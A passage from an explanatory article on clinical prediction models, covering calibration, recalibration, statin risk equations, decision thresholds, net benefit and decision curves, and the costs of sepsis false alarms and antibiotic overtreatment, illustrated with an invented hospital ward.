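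Rare events also make every Brier score look small. Covino, Cacciamani Fanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Early Warning Scores in Emergency Department Patients Aged 80 Years or Older*, used it to rank the calibration of five scores in 50,645 patients, 2.4% of whom died or went to intensive care within 24 hours. They named the Rapid Emergency Medicine Score as the best calibrated, with 0.0220. NEWS2 came last with 0.0229, and predicting the average risk for everyone would have scored 0.0238. With gaps this small, the ranking says little about how wrong any patient's predicted risk is. (Covino and colleagues also published calibration plots, which are more informative.)

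The expected calibration error is closer to what a hospital wants to know. It is the average gap between predicted and observed risk across groups of patients, weighted by group size. For the doubling model it is 5 percentage points, but the gap is 2 points for 700 patients and 24 points for the 100 at highest risk. The measure also doesn't show whether the predictions are too high or too low, and it depends on how patients are grouped. For the overconfident model, the error is 2.2 points with three groups and zero with all 1,000 patients in one group.

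The older Hosmer–Lemeshow test gives a p-value for whether the groups differ from the diagonal by more than chance. The result depends on sample size, so a badly calibrated model can pass in a small study and a model with trivial errors can fail in a huge one. Van Calster and colleagues advise against the test in both papers.

### How often researchers report calibration

Calibration is still missing from many studies. Three reviews from 2026 counted:

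- In *Deep learning for cardiovascular disease*, 31 of 69 studies (45%) reported any measure of calibration.
- In *The predictive value of machine learning for the response to anti-TNF-α therapy*, which covers drug treatment for Crohn's disease, 20 of 29 studies (69%) did. At least one of them gave a Hosmer–Lemeshow p-value without a curve.
- In *Risk of bias and applicability of prediction models*, on infections in dialysis patients, three studies gave a plot or a test, but none of the seven models came with a slope and intercept.

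These reviews cover different diseases, and none is about ward alerts, so their percentages may not apply to those alerts. Omitting calibration matters because the AUC does not measure it. *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence* compared several modelling methods for blood clots in the leg and found that methods with similar AUCs could differ substantially in calibration.

### Why predicted risks go wrong

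Overfitting is a common cause of a calibration slope below 1. A model that is too complex for the amount of data picks up chance patterns in the records of past patients. These patterns don't recur in new patients, so the model's predictions for them are too extreme.

A different event rate can shift all of a model's predictions. A model from a university hospital with many severe cases will often overestimate risk in a district hospital. But the event rate alone doesn't determine whether the predictions will be too high or too low. The 2019 paper describes a model of coronary artery disease from 18 centres where 31% of patients had the disease. The model overestimated risk in Innsbruck, with an intercept of −1.04 and a slope of 0.63, even though more patients there (44%) had the disease.

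Developers sometimes cause the problem. When events are rare, they may discard most of the patients without the event, or give extra weight to the patients with it, to balance the two classes. Suppose someone trained the ward's model on all 50 patients who deteriorated and a random 50 of the 950 who did not. The odds of deterioration in the training data would be 19 times too high, and so would the predicted odds. Risks of 2%, 6% and 24% would become about 28%, 55% and 86%. A 10% threshold would then select every patient on the ward, and the error would not be visible in the AUC.

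Testing and coding practices determine which patients count as having the event. Pall, Yadav and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Machine Learning for Type 2 Diabetes Risk Prediction*, trained a model on a US survey that included blood tests, in which 18.5% of people had diabetes. They then applied it to a telephone survey that asked people about their diagnoses, where the figure was 13.3%. In the second survey, people who didn't know they had diabetes would have counted as healthy. Among the 10% of people with the highest predictions, the model overestimated the frequency of diabetes by 10 to 15 percentage points. Pall and colleagues had also weighted the classes, so the change of survey may not explain all of the error. A hospital can change its recorded sepsis rate in the same way if it starts to test more often or codes sepsis differently.

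The patients themselves can change, as they did when COVID-19 arrived. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted alerts from the original Epic sepsis model in the three weeks before and after each health system's first case. The number of patients in hospital fell by 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634, but daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363. The share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%. Nurses at the University of Michigan complained of too many alerts, and the hospital switched the alerts off in April 2020.

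Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so fewer low-risk patients were in the beds. That explains part of the higher share, but not the rise in the number of alerts. Even if none of the missing patients would have triggered an alert, their absence would have raised the share to only 14%. The rest of the increase must have come from patients with higher scores. We don't know whether those scores were wrong, because the study didn't measure accuracy and many COVID-19 patients were in real danger.

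Slower changes add up too. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* follows a sepsis model that researchers trained on intensive care patients from 2008–2010. On patients from 2017–2019, at a 10% threshold, it produced 7 more false alarms and missed 1 more case per 100 admissions than it had in its own period. Some of that loss may be in ranking, not calibration. (Acting on a score can also change its calibration, by preventing the events it predicts, which a later section covers.)

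### The US heart-risk equations

The longest-running dispute over calibration concerns statins, the drugs that lower cholesterol. US doctors prescribe them based partly on a patient's predicted chance of a heart attack or stroke within ten years. From 2013 they calculated this risk with the Pooled Cohort Equations. The first validation, in 2014, found that predictions were accurate below 7.5%, the threshold for recommending a statin, and too high above it, according to *Cardiovascular Risk Prediction Models and Scores in the Era of Personalized Medicine*. *Changes in statin therapy eligibility under the 2026 versus 2018 dyslipidemia guidelines* puts the overestimate in today's population at 40% to 80%.

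In 2023 the American Heart Association introduced the PREVENT equations, built on the records of more than 3 million adults. They leave out race and add kidney function. Lee, Onwuzurike and colleagues (2025), in *PREVENT and PCE Models for Estimating ASCVD Risk Stratified by Statin Exposure*, compared both sets of equations with ten years of outcomes in 193,885 Californians who were not taking statins at the start:

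| Group by predicted risk | Older equations: predicted | Observed | PREVENT: predicted | Observed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% to under 7.5% | 6.2% | 3.6% | 6.1% | 5.2% |
| 7.5% to under 10% | 8.7% | 4.5% | 8.6% | 8.1% |
| 10% or more | 16.8% | 8.0% | 12.0% | 11.6% |

The AUCs were almost identical, at 0.725 for the older equations and 0.723 for PREVENT. The Hosmer–Lemeshow test rejected good calibration for both at p < 0.001, even though PREVENT's predicted risks were never off by more than a percentage point in these groups.

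Almost half of these people filled a statin prescription during the ten years, and statins prevent heart attacks. But a doctor deciding whether to prescribe a statin wants to know the risk without it. Among people who never filled a prescription, PREVENT's predictions looked too low. In the group with an average prediction of 8.6%, 13.5% had an event. The older equations did better among these people, since 8.3% had an event in the group they put at 8.6%.

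I would not read this as a vindication of the older equations.

Lee and colleagues grouped people by whether they started a statin after the study began. Someone who had a heart attack in the first year, before any prescription, counted as untreated, while someone who started a statin in year eight had to have gone seven years without an event. This moves events into the untreated group, so the 13.5% is probably too high, though nobody can tell from these data by how much.

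### What the current guideline uses

Improving the calibration of the risk equations meant deciding whether to keep the old thresholds for statin treatment. *Impact of PREVENT Cardiovascular Risk Equations on Statin Eligibility by Subgroup* reports that the average predicted risk among 50,123 patients at Vanderbilt's primary care clinics fell from 7.5% to 3.6% with the new equations. At the old thresholds, the number of patients eligible to start a statin would have fallen by 78%.

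The current US guideline, summarised in the American Heart Association's *Top Things to Know* (2026), replaced the older equations with PREVENT in March 2026 and lowered the treatment thresholds. According to Khan and Eaton's *Top Take-Home Messages for Clinicians*, doctors should now start treatment at a ten-year risk of 5%, and may reasonably do so from 3% after discussing it with the patient. For adults aged 30 to 59 below that level, a statin is also reasonable if their 30-year risk is at least 10% or their LDL cholesterol is 160–189 mg/dL. One reason for the lower thresholds is that trials found a net benefit starting at a ten-year event rate of 3%, according to Guideline Central's *AHA GUIDELINES Bundle (free trial)*.

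The new 5% threshold is a smaller change than it looks, because in Lee and colleagues' data, people with a predicted risk of 7.5% to 10% under the older equations had an observed risk of 4.5%.

*Statin Recommendations among US Adults with the 2026 Dyslipidemia Guidelines* (Diao, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) estimates the effects of the new equations and the lower threshold separately. Switching equations at the 7.5% threshold would remove 10.4 million adults from the group who take a statin or should be offered one. Lowering the threshold to 5% would restore 7.4 million, leaving a net loss of 3.0 million. If the weaker "reasonable" recommendations are also counted, the total rises by 20.8 million, mostly because of the 30-year criterion. The American College of Cardiology's *Long-Term ASCVD Risk Drives Expanded Statin Eligibility By 2026 Dyslipidemia Guideline* (2026) reports a similar estimate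 of nearly 25 million from a different sample. Most of this expansion therefore comes from a new policy on long-term risk, not from correcting the old equations.

### Calibration within subgroups

A model can be right on average but wrong for individual patients. Suppose the ward's top group consists of 50 medical patients with a real risk of 36% and 50 surgical patients with a real risk of 12%. Together they have 24 events, so a prediction of 24% for all of them lies on the diagonal. But 24% is twice the surgical patients' real risk and a third lower than the medical patients' real risk.

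The older heart equations had errors of this kind. *Hispanic/Latino ethnic background and genetic ancestry in relation to atherosclerotic cardiovascular disease* found that they overestimated risk among Hispanic adults overall, and more so among those of Caribbean background. A single correction for all Hispanic patients would leave some of that error in place.

New equations can also shift treatment between groups. At the 5% threshold, Diao and colleagues found that the share of Black adults taking or recommended a statin fell by 4.3 percentage points, compared with 1.5 points among White adults. They attribute the difference to the removal of race from the equation, where it had raised the predicted risk of Black patients. Judging which predictions were closer to the truth requires a calibration plot for each group, with enough events to draw it, not these counts alone.

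### Recalibration

The simplest repair is to change the intercept, which moves all the predicted risks up or down together. Changing the slope as well corrects their spread. A hospital with enough data can refit the model by re-estimating the weight of every input.

Shueh, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DIASENTINEL*, recalibrated a model that predicts type 2 diabetes within a year. Its average prediction was 21.3%, but only 6.0% of patients developed the disease. The fitted slope was 1.00 and the intercept −1.57, so the predictions were correctly spread but too high overall. The correction multiplies each patient's odds by about 0.21, which turns a prediction of 30% into one of 8%. After recalibration, patients in the high-risk group had an average prediction of 11.5% and an observed rate of 11.7%.

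On the ward, the same method lowers the doubling model's predictions of 4%, 12% and 48% to about 2.1%, 5.6% and 24.3%. At a 10% threshold, the hospital again treats 100 patients.

Correcting the formula requires outcomes from local patients. Adjusting only the intercept takes the fewest patients, and refitting the whole formula takes the most. The hospital should then check the corrected formula on other patients, because a formula will nearly always fit the data that produced it.

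Recalibration with a positive slope keeps patients in the same order, so a model with an AUC of 0.6 still has an AUC of 0.6 afterwards. It also doesn't make a late alert earlier, or distinguish the surgical patients from the medical ones in the example above unless someone recalibrates the two groups separately.

A correction for one hospital may also fail in the next. In *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction*, Eniolade (2026) tested five models that predict chronic kidney disease. Their calibration error was at most 0.022 on patients from the original Indian dataset, but between 0.68 and 0.76 on 97 patients from Boston. Only 24% of the Boston patients had the disease, so a model that predicted near-certain disease for everyone would have an error of about 0.76. This is an extreme case because the study is very small and seven of the 24 inputs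 were missing in Boston.

Local tuning doesn't make scores interchangeable between hospitals either. In the 2026 study by Wong and colleagues, the score at which the retrained Epic sepsis model caught 60% of cases ranged from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory in Georgia. Some of that variation reflects real differences between their patients, but a hospital that copied another's threshold could get far more or far fewer alerts than it expected.

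Hospitals also have to recalibrate more than once. *From Logistic Regression to Foundation Models*, a review of clinical prediction studies, found that calibration commonly got worse over 12 to 36 months, although few studies followed a model for more than a year. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice* reports that researchers periodically re-estimate one widely used family of heart surgery risk models for this reason. The choice of data matters each time. A hospital that had recalibrated its sepsis model on patients from April 2020 would have needed to do it again once planned operations resumed.

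## At what level of risk should clinicians act?

A hospital with a well-calibrated score still has to decide how high a patient's risk must be before staff act. The examples so far have used a threshold of 10% without justification. The right threshold depends on how much the treatment helps the patients who need it and how much it harms those who don't, so no measure of the score's accuracy can supply that number.

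### Deriving the threshold

Let B be the net gain from treating a patient who would otherwise have had the event, and H the net loss from treating one who would not. Nobody at the bedside knows which kind of patient this is, only that the risk of the event is p. On average, treatment gains p × B and loses (1 − p) × H. It does more good than harm when

p × B > (1 − p) × H, or equivalently p > H / (H + B)

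Suppose a treatment prevents a quarter of the deteriorations on the invented ward and seriously harms 1 in 40 of the patients who receive it. Suppose a serious harm is exactly as bad as a deterioration. H is 0.025. B is 0.25 − 0.025 = 0.225, because patients who were going to deteriorate can have side effects too. The threshold is 0.025 / (0.025 + 0.225) = 10%.

Counting patients leads to the same answer:

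| Real risk | Patients treated | Deteriorations averted | Serious harms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 700 | 3.5 | 17.5 |
| 6% | 200 | 3 | 5 |
| 24% | 100 | 6 | 2.5 |

Only the top group benefits on balance from treatment. Treating the middle group would be over-treatment, even though it would prevent three of those patients from deteriorating.

When a treatment prevents a fixed share of events, a quick way to find the threshold is to divide the rate of serious harm by that share. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) gives the example of a drug that causes a serious side effect in 1% of patients. The threshold is 10% if the drug prevents 10% of heart attacks and 5% if it prevents 20%, so a more effective drug is worth giving to people at lower risk.

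Patients may not consider the two harms equally bad. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) multiplies the threshold by the weight a patient gives to a treatment harm relative to the event. A ward patient's threshold would rise from 10% to 20% if they thought the side effect was twice as bad as a deterioration, and fall to 5% if they thought it was half as bad.

*Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* (Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues, 2019) calculates a threshold for the model from the previous section, which estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Each outcome is scored by the percentage of women who would die or suffer severe illness. A missed cancer scores 95, a cancer that doctors find and treat 15, an unnecessary operation 5 and a correct all-clear 0. B is therefore 95 − 15 = 80 and H is 5 − 0 = 5, which gives a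 threshold of 5 / 85, or about 6%. The scores are rough estimates, but anyone who disagrees with one can change it and recalculate the threshold.

*Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025) points out that the rule assumes a calibrated score. With the doubling model, a 10% threshold would also select the middle group.

### A disease or an outcome?

A sepsis model estimates the chance of a diagnosis, while a deterioration score estimates the chance of the outcome that treatment is meant to prevent. Djulbegovic and colleagues warn that someone who confuses the two can count the same outcome twice, once in the probability and again in the benefit of treatment.

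Suppose that only infected patients deteriorate, and that a fifth of them do. The same treatment then averts 5 deteriorations per 100 infected patients and causes 2.5 serious harms, a net gain of 2.5. Treating 100 uninfected patients causes the same 2.5 harms with no benefit, so doctors should treat when the chance of infection is above 50%. A patient with a 50% chance of infection has a 10% chance of deteriorating, so this is equivalent to the earlier threshold of a 10% chance of deterioration. But a hospital that applied the 10% threshold to a score for infection would treat some patients with only a 2% chance of deteriorating, and would harm five of them for every one it helped.

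### Net benefit

A threshold implies an exchange rate between true and false positives. At 10% the odds are 1 to 9, so finding one patient who will deteriorate is worth nine false alarms. Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*, built this exchange rate into a single measure, net benefit:

net benefit = TP / n − (FP / n) × t / (1 − t)

Here TP and FP are the numbers of true and false positives, n is the number of patients assessed and t is the threshold. For an alert on the ward's top group, net benefit at 10% is 0.024 − 0.076 / 9, or about 0.0156. The last column below translates each result into patients, using the treatment described above:

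| Strategy at a 10% threshold | True positives | False positives | Net benefit | Deteriorations averted minus serious harms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Treat nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Correct model (top group) | 24 | 76 | 0.0156 | 6 − 2.5 = 3.5 |
| Doubling model (top two groups) | 36 | 264 | 0.0067 | 9 − 7.5 = 1.5 |
| Treat everyone | 50 | 950 | −0.0556 | 12.5 − 25 = −12.5 |

A net benefit of 0.0156 is equivalent to finding about 16 patients per 1,000 who will deteriorate, with no false alarms. The doubling model finds more of the patients who deteriorate than the correct model does, but its extra false alarms cancel more than half of the benefit.

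Hoessly (2026), in *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none*, rewrites the formula in terms of positive predictive value (PPV):

net benefit = share of patients flagged × (PPV − t) / (1 − t)

An alert is therefore better than treating nobody only if its positive predictive value is higher than the threshold. The alert on the top group has a positive predictive value of 24%, so at a threshold of 24% its net benefit is zero. That would be the right threshold if the treatment seriously harmed 6 in 100 patients instead of 2.5, because treating the top group would then avert six deteriorations and cause six serious harms.

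Hoessly gives a matching rule for comparing an alert with treating everyone. The alert is better only if the event rate among patients without an alert is below the threshold. On the ward, 26 of these 900 patients deteriorate, or 2.9%, which is well below a threshold of 10%, so the alert meets this condition.

When Michigan researchers tested the original Epic sepsis model, 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. By the same check, an alert at that setting has positive net benefit only for actions worth taking at a risk below 12%. If the only patients who could gain were the 183 whom clinicians had not treated in time, only 2.6% of alerts could help. That might justify a nurse's visit, but it is a weak case for giving every flagged patient antibiotics.

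### Decision curves

People will disagree about the threshold, so Vickers and Elkin proposed plotting net benefit across a range of thresholds. The plot is called a decision curve, with the threshold on the horizontal axis and net benefit on the vertical axis. These are some of its points for the ward, where each model flags every patient whose predicted risk reaches the threshold:

| Threshold | False alarms worth one true positive | Correct model | Doubling model | Treat everyone |
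| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3% | 32 | 0.0278 | 0.0206 | 0.0206 |
| 5% | 19 | 0.0221 | 0.0221 | 0 |
| 10% | 9 | 0.0156 | 0.0067 | −0.0556 |
| 20% | 4 | 0.0050 | 0.0050 | −0.1875 |
| 30% | 2.3 | 0 | −0.0086 | −0.3571 |

At thresholds of 5% and 20%, the doubling model does no harm because it puts every patient on the correct side of the threshold. At 30%, it is worse than no model because it flags the 100 patients in the top group, whose real risk of 24% is too low to justify the treatment.

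Overestimating risk tends to make net benefit negative at high thresholds, as in this example. Underestimating risk causes harm at low thresholds, where using a model can be worse than treating everyone. Vickers and colleagues cite a prostate cancer model that underestimated risk and had a lower net benefit than biopsying every man with a raised blood test.

Pall and colleagues tested a diabetes model that overestimated risk in its second survey, and they report that its net benefit turned negative above a threshold of 18%. A negative net benefit means that the proportion of flagged people who had diabetes was below the threshold. Pall and colleagues explain it as more false alarms than true detections, which isn't quite right, because at 18% one true detection is worth about 4.6 false alarms.

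Doctors should agree on a range of reasonable thresholds before they look at the decision curve. For the ovarian tumour model, the choice was between conservative and more extensive surgery, and clinicians from several countries settled on a range of 5% to 40%. Van Calster and colleagues found that using the model had a higher net benefit throughout that range than giving every woman extensive surgery or every woman conservative surgery. At a threshold of 10%, the model flagged 578 of 894 women, 414 of whom had cancer, for a net benefit of 0.443, compared with 0.428 for extensive surgery for every woman. At this threshold, the difference is equivalent to sparing 13 in every 100 women an unnecessary extensive operation without missing any more cancers.

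Vickers and colleagues describe using the curve to choose the threshold as a fundamental misunderstanding. In the ward example, the correct model's net benefit is highest at the lowest threshold in the table, but only because false alarms count for so little there. That result does not show whether false alarms really do so little harm.

### Thresholds chosen by formula

Many researchers choose the threshold that maximises the Youden index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. On the ward, flagging the top group gives 0.48 + 0.92 − 1 = 0.40. Flagging the top two groups gives 0.72 + 0.72 − 1 = 0.44, so maximising the index means treating the 300 patients in those two groups. With the treatment described above, treating the extra 200 patients would prevent three deteriorations and cause five serious harms.

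The index gives sensitivity and specificity equal weight. Van Calster and colleagues note that this amounts to setting the threshold at the event rate, which is 5% on the ward. The threshold would be the same whether the treatment was harmless or as risky as an operation.

A default threshold of 50% is no better, because it treats a missed event and a false alarm as equally bad. No patient on the ward reaches a 50% risk, so the score would never trigger an alert. It would still be 95% accurate, because 950 of the 1,000 patients don't deteriorate. Alerting on the top group is useful, but it makes 102 errors (76 false alarms and 26 missed events), compared with 50 for no alerts. In the ovarian data that Wynants and colleagues used, a 50% threshold missed 24% of cancers and the 6% threshold missed 2%.

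Some hospitals start from a target instead, such as catching at least 90% of events. Van Calster and colleagues object that the same target can require very different thresholds in different populations. On the ward, the top two groups contain only 72% of the events, so a 90% target would mean flagging everyone.

Thresholds chosen from the data also vary by chance, even though the harms of the treatment stay the same. Wynants and colleagues point out that another sample of patients from the same population could produce a different "best" threshold, especially if the sample is small.

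### When staff can't answer every alert

Net benefit assumes that staff act on every alert. Suppose the ward's team has time to treat only 50 of the 100 patients in the top group. The score doesn't distinguish between those patients, so the 50 would include about 12 who will deteriorate, and net benefit would fall by half to 0.0078. Singh, Shah and Vickers, in *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models*, call what remains under such limits the realised net benefit. One of their examples is a model for intensive care admission in a hospital with only three free beds.

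The order in which staff respond also matters. Suppose the team can treat 100 patients but the doubling model has flagged 300. If staff take the alerts as they arrive, they will reach about 12 of the 36 patients who will deteriorate, for a net benefit of 0.0022. If they start with the highest scores, they will treat the top group and achieve the full 0.0156. When staff time is tightly limited and staff work from a ranked list, good ranking can make up for poor calibration.

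*Beyond predictive metrics* tests a simulation of this kind on data about return visits to the emergency department at a Los Angeles hospital. Each day in the simulation, a provider selects the two highest-risk patients not already selected, and the simulation estimates how many return visits this prevents and how much money it saves. Under this rule, a patient who ranks third on a busy day gets no help, although the same score might have ranked first on a quieter day.

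A hospital can also raise its threshold until its staff can handle the alerts. This may be sensible, but it is rationing, because some patients who would benefit from treatment no longer get it. The hospital should know what threshold it would use with enough staff, so that it can see how much benefit patients lose because of the shortage. Spare capacity is no reason to go below that threshold, because the treatment would still do the ward's middle group more harm than good if the hospital had twice as many nurses.

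Sometimes a shortage changes the threshold itself. Wynants and colleagues note that where waiting lists for specialist care are long, a false positive also delays care for a patient who needs it, so H is larger.

### Objections to net benefit

Critics can fairly ask whose values determine how missed cases are weighed against unnecessary treatment. Doctors' judgements tend to differ from patients', and experts disagree among themselves. Wynants and colleagues note that the US heart associations lowered the threshold for statins in 2013 and another national panel then raised it.

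*Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models* gives the usual reply that these judgements are subjective, so researchers should plot a range of exchange rates. On the ward, flagging only the top group is the best policy at any threshold between 6% and 24%, so a doctor who accepts four false alarms per true positive and a colleague who accepts fifteen can both support the same alert. If the best policy changes within the reasonable range, Vickers and colleagues would call the model's benefit unproven, or limited to people with particular preferences.

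A single threshold also ignores differences between patients. A drug that strains the kidneys is more dangerous for someone whose kidneys are already failing, so H is higher for that patient. Defenders answer that a decision curve is a research tool for judging a score, and that doctors can still discuss the predicted risk with each patient. Wynants and colleagues prefer to tell patients their predicted risk when there is time to discuss it, but accept fixed risk groups in emergencies. This defence is stronger in a clinic than on a ward, where software applies the same threshold to every patient before anyone discusses the risk with them.

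The treatment effect is a more serious problem, because net benefit relies on an assumed value for it. If the treatment on the ward prevents a tenth of deteriorations instead of a quarter, the threshold rises to 25%. Treating the top group then prevents 2.4 deteriorations and causes 2.5 serious harms. The validation data would be the same in either case, so nobody could detect the mistake from them.

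Vickers and colleagues reply that the treatment effect is part of the threshold, so a wide enough range of thresholds covers uncertainty about the effect. This helps only if the effect is roughly known. The calculation also assumes that treatment prevents the same share of events at every level of risk, which a later section examines. *Development and evaluating multimarker models for guiding treatment decisions* sets out an alternative for cases with suitable trial data, which is to predict the treatment effect for each patient and treat those whose expected benefit outweighs the harms and burden.

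There is also a technical complaint about scale. *Decision curve analysis revisited* shows that the gap between two models changes if researchers count correctly untreated patients instead of correctly treated ones. At the 10% threshold, the correct model beats the doubling model by 0.009 on the usual scale, which is in true positives. On the other scale, which is in unnecessary treatments avoided, the gap is 0.08, nine times as large. The same model wins on both scales, but a reader who sees only one number could easily misjudge the size of its advantage.

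Statisticians disagree about whether decision curves need confidence intervals. Hoessly recommends them because net benefit varies from sample to sample. Vickers and colleagues compare the choice to picking a bus route, where a person in a hurry should take the one that has averaged 30 minutes over the one that has averaged 35, even if the difference isn't statistically significant. But a hospital, unlike a person in a hurry, can often wait and collect more data. With a sample the size of the ward, the top group's true risk could be as low as 17%. Even then, the alert would be worthwhile at a 10% threshold, but it may not be at 20%.

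### Antibiotics for suspected sepsis

Doctors often apply the same logic without numbers. The current international guidelines on sepsis, by Prescott, Antonelli and colleagues (2026), in *Surviving Sepsis Campaign*, divide patients by how likely sepsis is. It is "probable" when it is the most likely diagnosis, and "possible" when another diagnosis is also likely. The guidelines also ask whether the patient is in septic shock, a failure of the circulation that makes death more likely. The Society of Critical Care Medicine's *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* lists the resulting advice on antibiotics:

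| Patient | When to give antibiotics | Recommendation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shock, and sepsis is at least possible | Immediately, ideally within 1 hour | Strong |
| No shock, sepsis probable or definite | Immediately, ideally within 1 hour | Strong |
| No shock, sepsis possible | Investigate rapidly, then treat within 3 hours of first suspicion if concern persists | Conditional |
| No shock, infection unlikely | Defer, and monitor closely | Conditional |

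The threshold formula explains this pattern. Suppose, with invented numbers, that unnecessary antibiotics do as much harm as one death per 200 patients treated. Suppose also that treating immediately, rather than after three hours of tests, saves 1 in 100 infected patients without shock and 8 in 100 with it. Immediate treatment is then justified when the chance of infection is above 33% (0.005 / 0.015) without shock, or above 6% (0.005 / 0.085) with it, so a patient in shock should get antibiotics even if infection is only one of several possible explanations.

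Nobody can estimate the real numbers with much confidence. The Society rates the certainty of the evidence behind all four recommendations as very low, including the two strong ones. Under the guidelines' definitions, most or all such patients should receive a strongly recommended treatment, while a conditional recommendation leaves more room for circumstances and patients' values. In CHEST Physician's *Updated sepsis guidelines balance rapid treatment initiation, antibiotic stewardship*, the Minnesota intensive care director Kathryn Pendleton welcomes "a more risk-based approach" but adds that doctors will sometimes guess wrong.

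The guidelines recommend NEWS2 as one of several suitable screening tools, but a NEWS2 total measures how ill a patient is, not whether infection is the cause. The invented surgical patient has 6 points, a fever and fast breathing. She is not in shock, and two days after bowel surgery those signs could have several causes. If her doctors judge sepsis possible but not probable, they have up to three hours to investigate, which is also the English limit for her NEWS2 band. If a scan showed a leak from her bowel, sepsis could become probable and she should get antibiotics at once, even with the same 6 points.

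### A different threshold for each action

The same guidelines require different levels of certainty for different actions. Doctors should take blood cultures as soon as possible from anyone with at least possible sepsis, because the test is quick and fairly harmless. Ambulance crews should consider antibiotics only if sepsis is probable or definite, the patient's blood pressure is low and a hospital assessment is more than an hour away. The guidelines advise giving a large volume of fluid within three hours only for patients in shock or with other signs that sepsis has reduced the blood supply to their organs.

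Clinicians' intuitive thresholds vary even more widely. Doctors may treat malaria even when it is not very probable, but they want to be almost certain before giving chemotherapy for a suspicious spot on the lung (*Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*).

A hospital could build the same idea into a score. On the ward, extra observations might be worthwhile at a risk of 5%, the treatment at 10% and transfer to intensive care at 25%. With these thresholds, 300 patients would get extra observations and 100 of them would also get the treatment, but nobody would go to intensive care on the score alone. A single alert threshold for all three actions would be too high or too low for at least two of them.

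A threshold that suits one action can be dangerous for another. *Development and external validation of an interpretable machine learning model* describes a model that predicts death in hospital among patients in neurocritical care, the intensive care of brain injury and similar conditions. In decision curve analysis, the model did better than both default strategies at the thresholds tested, yet nearly 70% of the patients it classed as high risk in the external validation survived to leave hospital. The study warns doctors not to use the threshold as a reason to limit or withdraw treatment. A prediction that is right about three times in ten may be a good reason to watch a patient more closely, but withdrawing life support because of it could kill someone who would otherwise have survived to leave hospital.

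## What do false alarms cost patients and staff?

On the invented ward, the treatment seriously harms 1 in 40 of the patients who receive it. In practice, how much a false alarm burdens patients and staff depends on what staff do next. A nurse may check the patient and leave, or a doctor may order antibiotics, a large volume of fluid and a bed in intensive care.

### Extra checks and tests

A bedside check takes a few minutes and carries little risk, though at night it wakes the patient. Joshi and colleagues list lost sleep and anxiety among the effects of repeated checks, but they did not measure either.

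Blood cultures can give false positives. In *Likelihood of Bacterial Infection in Immunocompromised Patients Treated With IV Antibiotics*, Gupta, Millham and colleagues (2026) reviewed the records of 350 patients whom emergency doctors at nine US hospitals had tested and treated for possible sepsis. Blood cultures were positive in 59 patients, but the reviewers judged that 19 of those results were caused by contamination, usually from the skin. If an alert prompts cultures in patients who are less likely to be infected, a larger share of the positive results will be false.

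One test or treatment can also lead to others. The trade publication Physician's Weekly reports on more than 50,000 patients at 11 Pittsburgh-affiliated hospitals before and after the US government introduced its SEP-1 quality measure for sepsis. Lactate tests rose by 50%, large fluid infusions by 30% and broad-spectrum antibiotics by 10%, with no significant change in hospital deaths. SEP-1 is a reporting rule, not a risk score, but an alert linked to the same set of orders could have similar effects.

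### Antibiotics for patients without a bacterial infection

Several teams have gone back through patients' records to judge how many of those treated for suspected sepsis had a bacterial infection. The share who probably or certainly did not was:

- 31.5% of 600 patients given broad-spectrum antibiotics (drugs that kill many kinds of bacteria) at seven US hospitals, according to Shappell, Yu and Klompas (2025), in *Frequency of Antibiotic Overtreatment and Associated Harms in Patients*.
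- 35.9% of 218 patients at one academic centre, according to Bae, Smith and Monogue (2022), in *A case–control study evaluating the unnecessary use of intravenous broad-spectrum antibiotics*.
- 29.4% of 269 patients in a department with standardised sepsis screening, according to *Presence of bacterial infection and duration of antibiotic therapy in patients*.
- 40.9% of the patients with normal immune systems in Gupta and colleagues' study, and 50.5% of those with weakened ones.

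In Shappell and colleagues' study, 13.2% of patients definitely had no bacterial infection, and another 18.3% had one that was possible but less likely. Roughly a third therefore had no likely bacterial infection, though this share depends on how reviewers handle doubtful cases. A doctor had suspected infection in the study's patients, so the share would probably be higher if a hospital gave antibiotics to everyone a score flagged.

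Within 90 days, 17.3% of Shappell and colleagues' patients had a complication that antibiotics may have caused. According to the emergency medicine blog St Emlyn's, in *JC* (2025), 8.0% of patients acquired resistant bacteria, 2.7% had acute kidney injury and 2.0% had *Clostridioides difficile*, a bowel infection that often follows antibiotics. Complications were nearly as common in patients without a likely infection, at 14.8%. In that group, about 28 patients, or 1 in 21 of all 600, may have been harmed by a drug they probably didn't need.

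This is probably an overestimate, because the study had no untreated group and sick patients can develop kidney injury even without antibiotics. But if antibiotics caused only half of the kidney injuries and *C. difficile* infections, the rate of serious harm would still be about 2.4%, close to the 1 in 40 on the invented ward.

Milder side effects are more common. Tamma and colleagues (2017) followed 1,488 inpatients on antibiotics and found that 20% had at least one adverse event, most often in the gut (abstract in *Hot Topics*, a medical library's post by katheride). The rate was also 20% for courses given without a clinical reason.

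Taylor, Palakshappa and Chou studied 113,764 emergency patients at 12 hospitals who had early signs of possible sepsis but were not in shock. They classed 22.5% as overtreated because they received intravenous antibiotics within three hours but never met the Adult Sepsis Event definition. *C. difficile* was more common in this group than in patients who had neither sepsis nor rapid antibiotics, and hospital mortality was 2.4% compared with 2.1%. The drugs may not have caused either difference, since doctors probably gave rapid antibiotics to the patients who looked worse. The sepsis definition requires organ damage, so some "overtreated" patients may have had ordinary pneumonia that needed antibiotics.

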